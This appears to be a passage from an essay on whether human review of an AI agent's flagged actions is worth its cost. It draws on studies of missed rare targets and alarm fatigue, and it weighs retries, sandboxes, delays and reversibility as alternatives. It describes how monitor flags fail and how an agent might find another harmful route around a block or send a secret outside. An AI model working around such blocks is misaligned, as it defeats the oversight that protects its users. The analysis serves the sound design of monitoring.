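The best workplace test of whether reviewers miss more when targets are rare comes from breast screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer,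 and missed 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

A fall in detection from 88 to 70 percent raises the break-even precision in the main example only from 0.0057 to 0.0071 percent, which the example detector still meets at a base rate of one in a million. Specialists looking for rare targets in their own work did far better than Anthropic's testers. Reading mammograms is a different skill from reading shell commands, but the study makes 80 percent detection by a reviewer seem possible.

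According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one research group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one helped. The group inserted short bursts of searches where targets were common and told people after each search whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. A team could copy this remedy by periodically giving reviewers a short batch of known harmful actions.

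Telling reviewers the outcome of every ordinary flag could make them perform worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after each case, perhaps because it kept confirming there was nothing to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation for why people miss rare targets in the title of their 60-person study, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter shifts may help more than changes to feedback.

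### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

People may also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. A reviewer who did the same with the example detector's flags, at a base rate of one in a thousand, would examine about one flag in twelve. If the reviewer picked those flags at random, more than nine in ten of the flagged harms would go through unread.

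Hospital monitor alarms are closer in precision to flags on agents. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes research in which 551 hours of video from a children's hospital captured 11,745 alarms, of which only 50, or 0.4 percent, required action. The median response took 10.4 minutes. *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* (HealthExec) adds that nurses took 15 percent longer to respond with each hour of their shift, but responded in 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. They had evidently learned which alarms to take seriously. Reviewers could learn this too if each flag included what the action might destroy.

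*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York clinics. These clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. This suggests that a team should merge repeated flags on the same branch or file. But the study was observational, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, as it would have if people had got used to them.

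Other studies found that people did not respond less to warnings when more of them were false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, analysed 497 warnings that two aircraft might get too close, 47 percent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them more slowly. They often acted before the warning, so they were not relying on it alone. A reviewer who sees only a command and a flag has no such independent view of the situation. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that drivers ignored warning sounds whether or not they were reliable, and cites simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

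The evidence that people miss rare targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that false alarms make them stop responding. Both effects would lower h and so raise the break-even precision. For example, if reviewers stop half as many harms, the flags have to be right twice as often to break even.

### Responses that make a false flag cheap

The cheapest alternative to human review is to return the block to the agent, as auto mode does. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Suppose a retry costs 5 cents and prevents the harm half the time, while in the other half the agent finds another harmful route. With a loss of 100,000 dollars, the break-even precision is one in a million. Handling 100,000 flags a day would cost 5,000 dollars, compared with 500,000 dollars for human review.

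The 5 cents doesn't cover harmless work that the agent can't do any other way. If the task is to delete a branch, there may be no safer path, and the user has to step in or leave the branch in place. An agent that is wrongly sure it owns the branch also needs a reason it can check. "This branch has recent commits by someone else" is more likely to change its plan than a refusal with no explanation.

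Instead of predicting what a command will do, the system can run it in a sandbox on an isolated copy and compare the copy before and after. This would reveal, for example, that a clean-up script deletes 40 files instead of 4. But a trial deletion of a branch would show only that the branch disappears, not that a colleague needs it. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because developers must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Once the sandbox exists, checking each flag takes little effort, so it suits teams with many similar actions.

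Delaying an action works when nobody needs it done at once. A system could hold the deletion of old branches for a day and notify whoever last worked on them. Those people can recognise their own work in seconds, so their check is faster and better than a stranger's review. But colleagues who get twenty notices a day may stop reading them. Delay also doesn't suit an agent that needs the result for its next step.

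A harmful action costs less when it can be undone. If the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days and restoring one costs 200 dollars, a 5-dollar review by someone who catches 80 percent of harmful deletions breaks even only when 3.1 percent of flags are right. The example detector's flags on such deletions would still be worth reviewing at a base rate of one in a thousand, but not at one in a million. Anthropic similarly lets the agent edit project files without a classifier check because developers can review those edits through version control. But undoing a deletion works only if someone notices it within the 30 days, and developers can't recall a secret that the agent has already sent to an outside address.

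These options leave reviewers with the flags where human review helps most, which are those on actions that the company can't undo or test and for which the agent has found no safer alternative.

### If the assumed loss is very large

The break-even precision falls as the assumed loss grows, so anyone who assumes a large enough loss can justify any number of flags. At a loss of 10 million dollars and a base rate of one in a million, reviewing one of the example detector's flags is worth 720 dollars if the reviewer stops 80 percent of harms and about 122 dollars if the reviewer stops 13.6 percent. If the loss is above about 62 million dollars, having the 80 percent reviewer check every action would be worth the cost, and the detector would be unnecessary.

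The objection is right that the formula puts no upper limit on the number of flags, but the loss and the base rate have to describe the same events. If one harmful misprediction in 10,000 costs a billion dollars and the rest cost 1,000 dollars each, the average loss is about 101,000 dollars. Multiplying a billion dollars by the rate of all harmful mispredictions would overstate the expected loss by a factor of nearly 10,000. A team planning for billion-dollar losses needs the rate of those losses, which is even harder to measure than the rate of all harmful mispredictions.

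A large potential loss also makes reviewers' mistakes more expensive. Turan's study treats missing an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as escalating a safe one. On the 125 hard cases, when the model leaves out reviewer fatigue, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total loss. Turan chose the ratio and notes that a less extreme one would change the result. Once the reviewer tires, escalating everything lets more dangerous actions through, and a larger loss from each miss makes that worse. With a fixed number of reviewers, the best threshold is the one that stops the most harm. If every harm causes the same loss, that threshold is the same whether the loss is $100,000 or $10 billion.

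Finally, the company should compare reviews with other ways to prevent the same loss. Reviewing 100,000 flags a day costs more than 180 million dollars a year, and even careful reviewers would miss one flagged harm in five. If the company fears that the agent will delete a production database, it can deny the agent permission to do so, which costs little and doesn't depend on anyone noticing the right flag.
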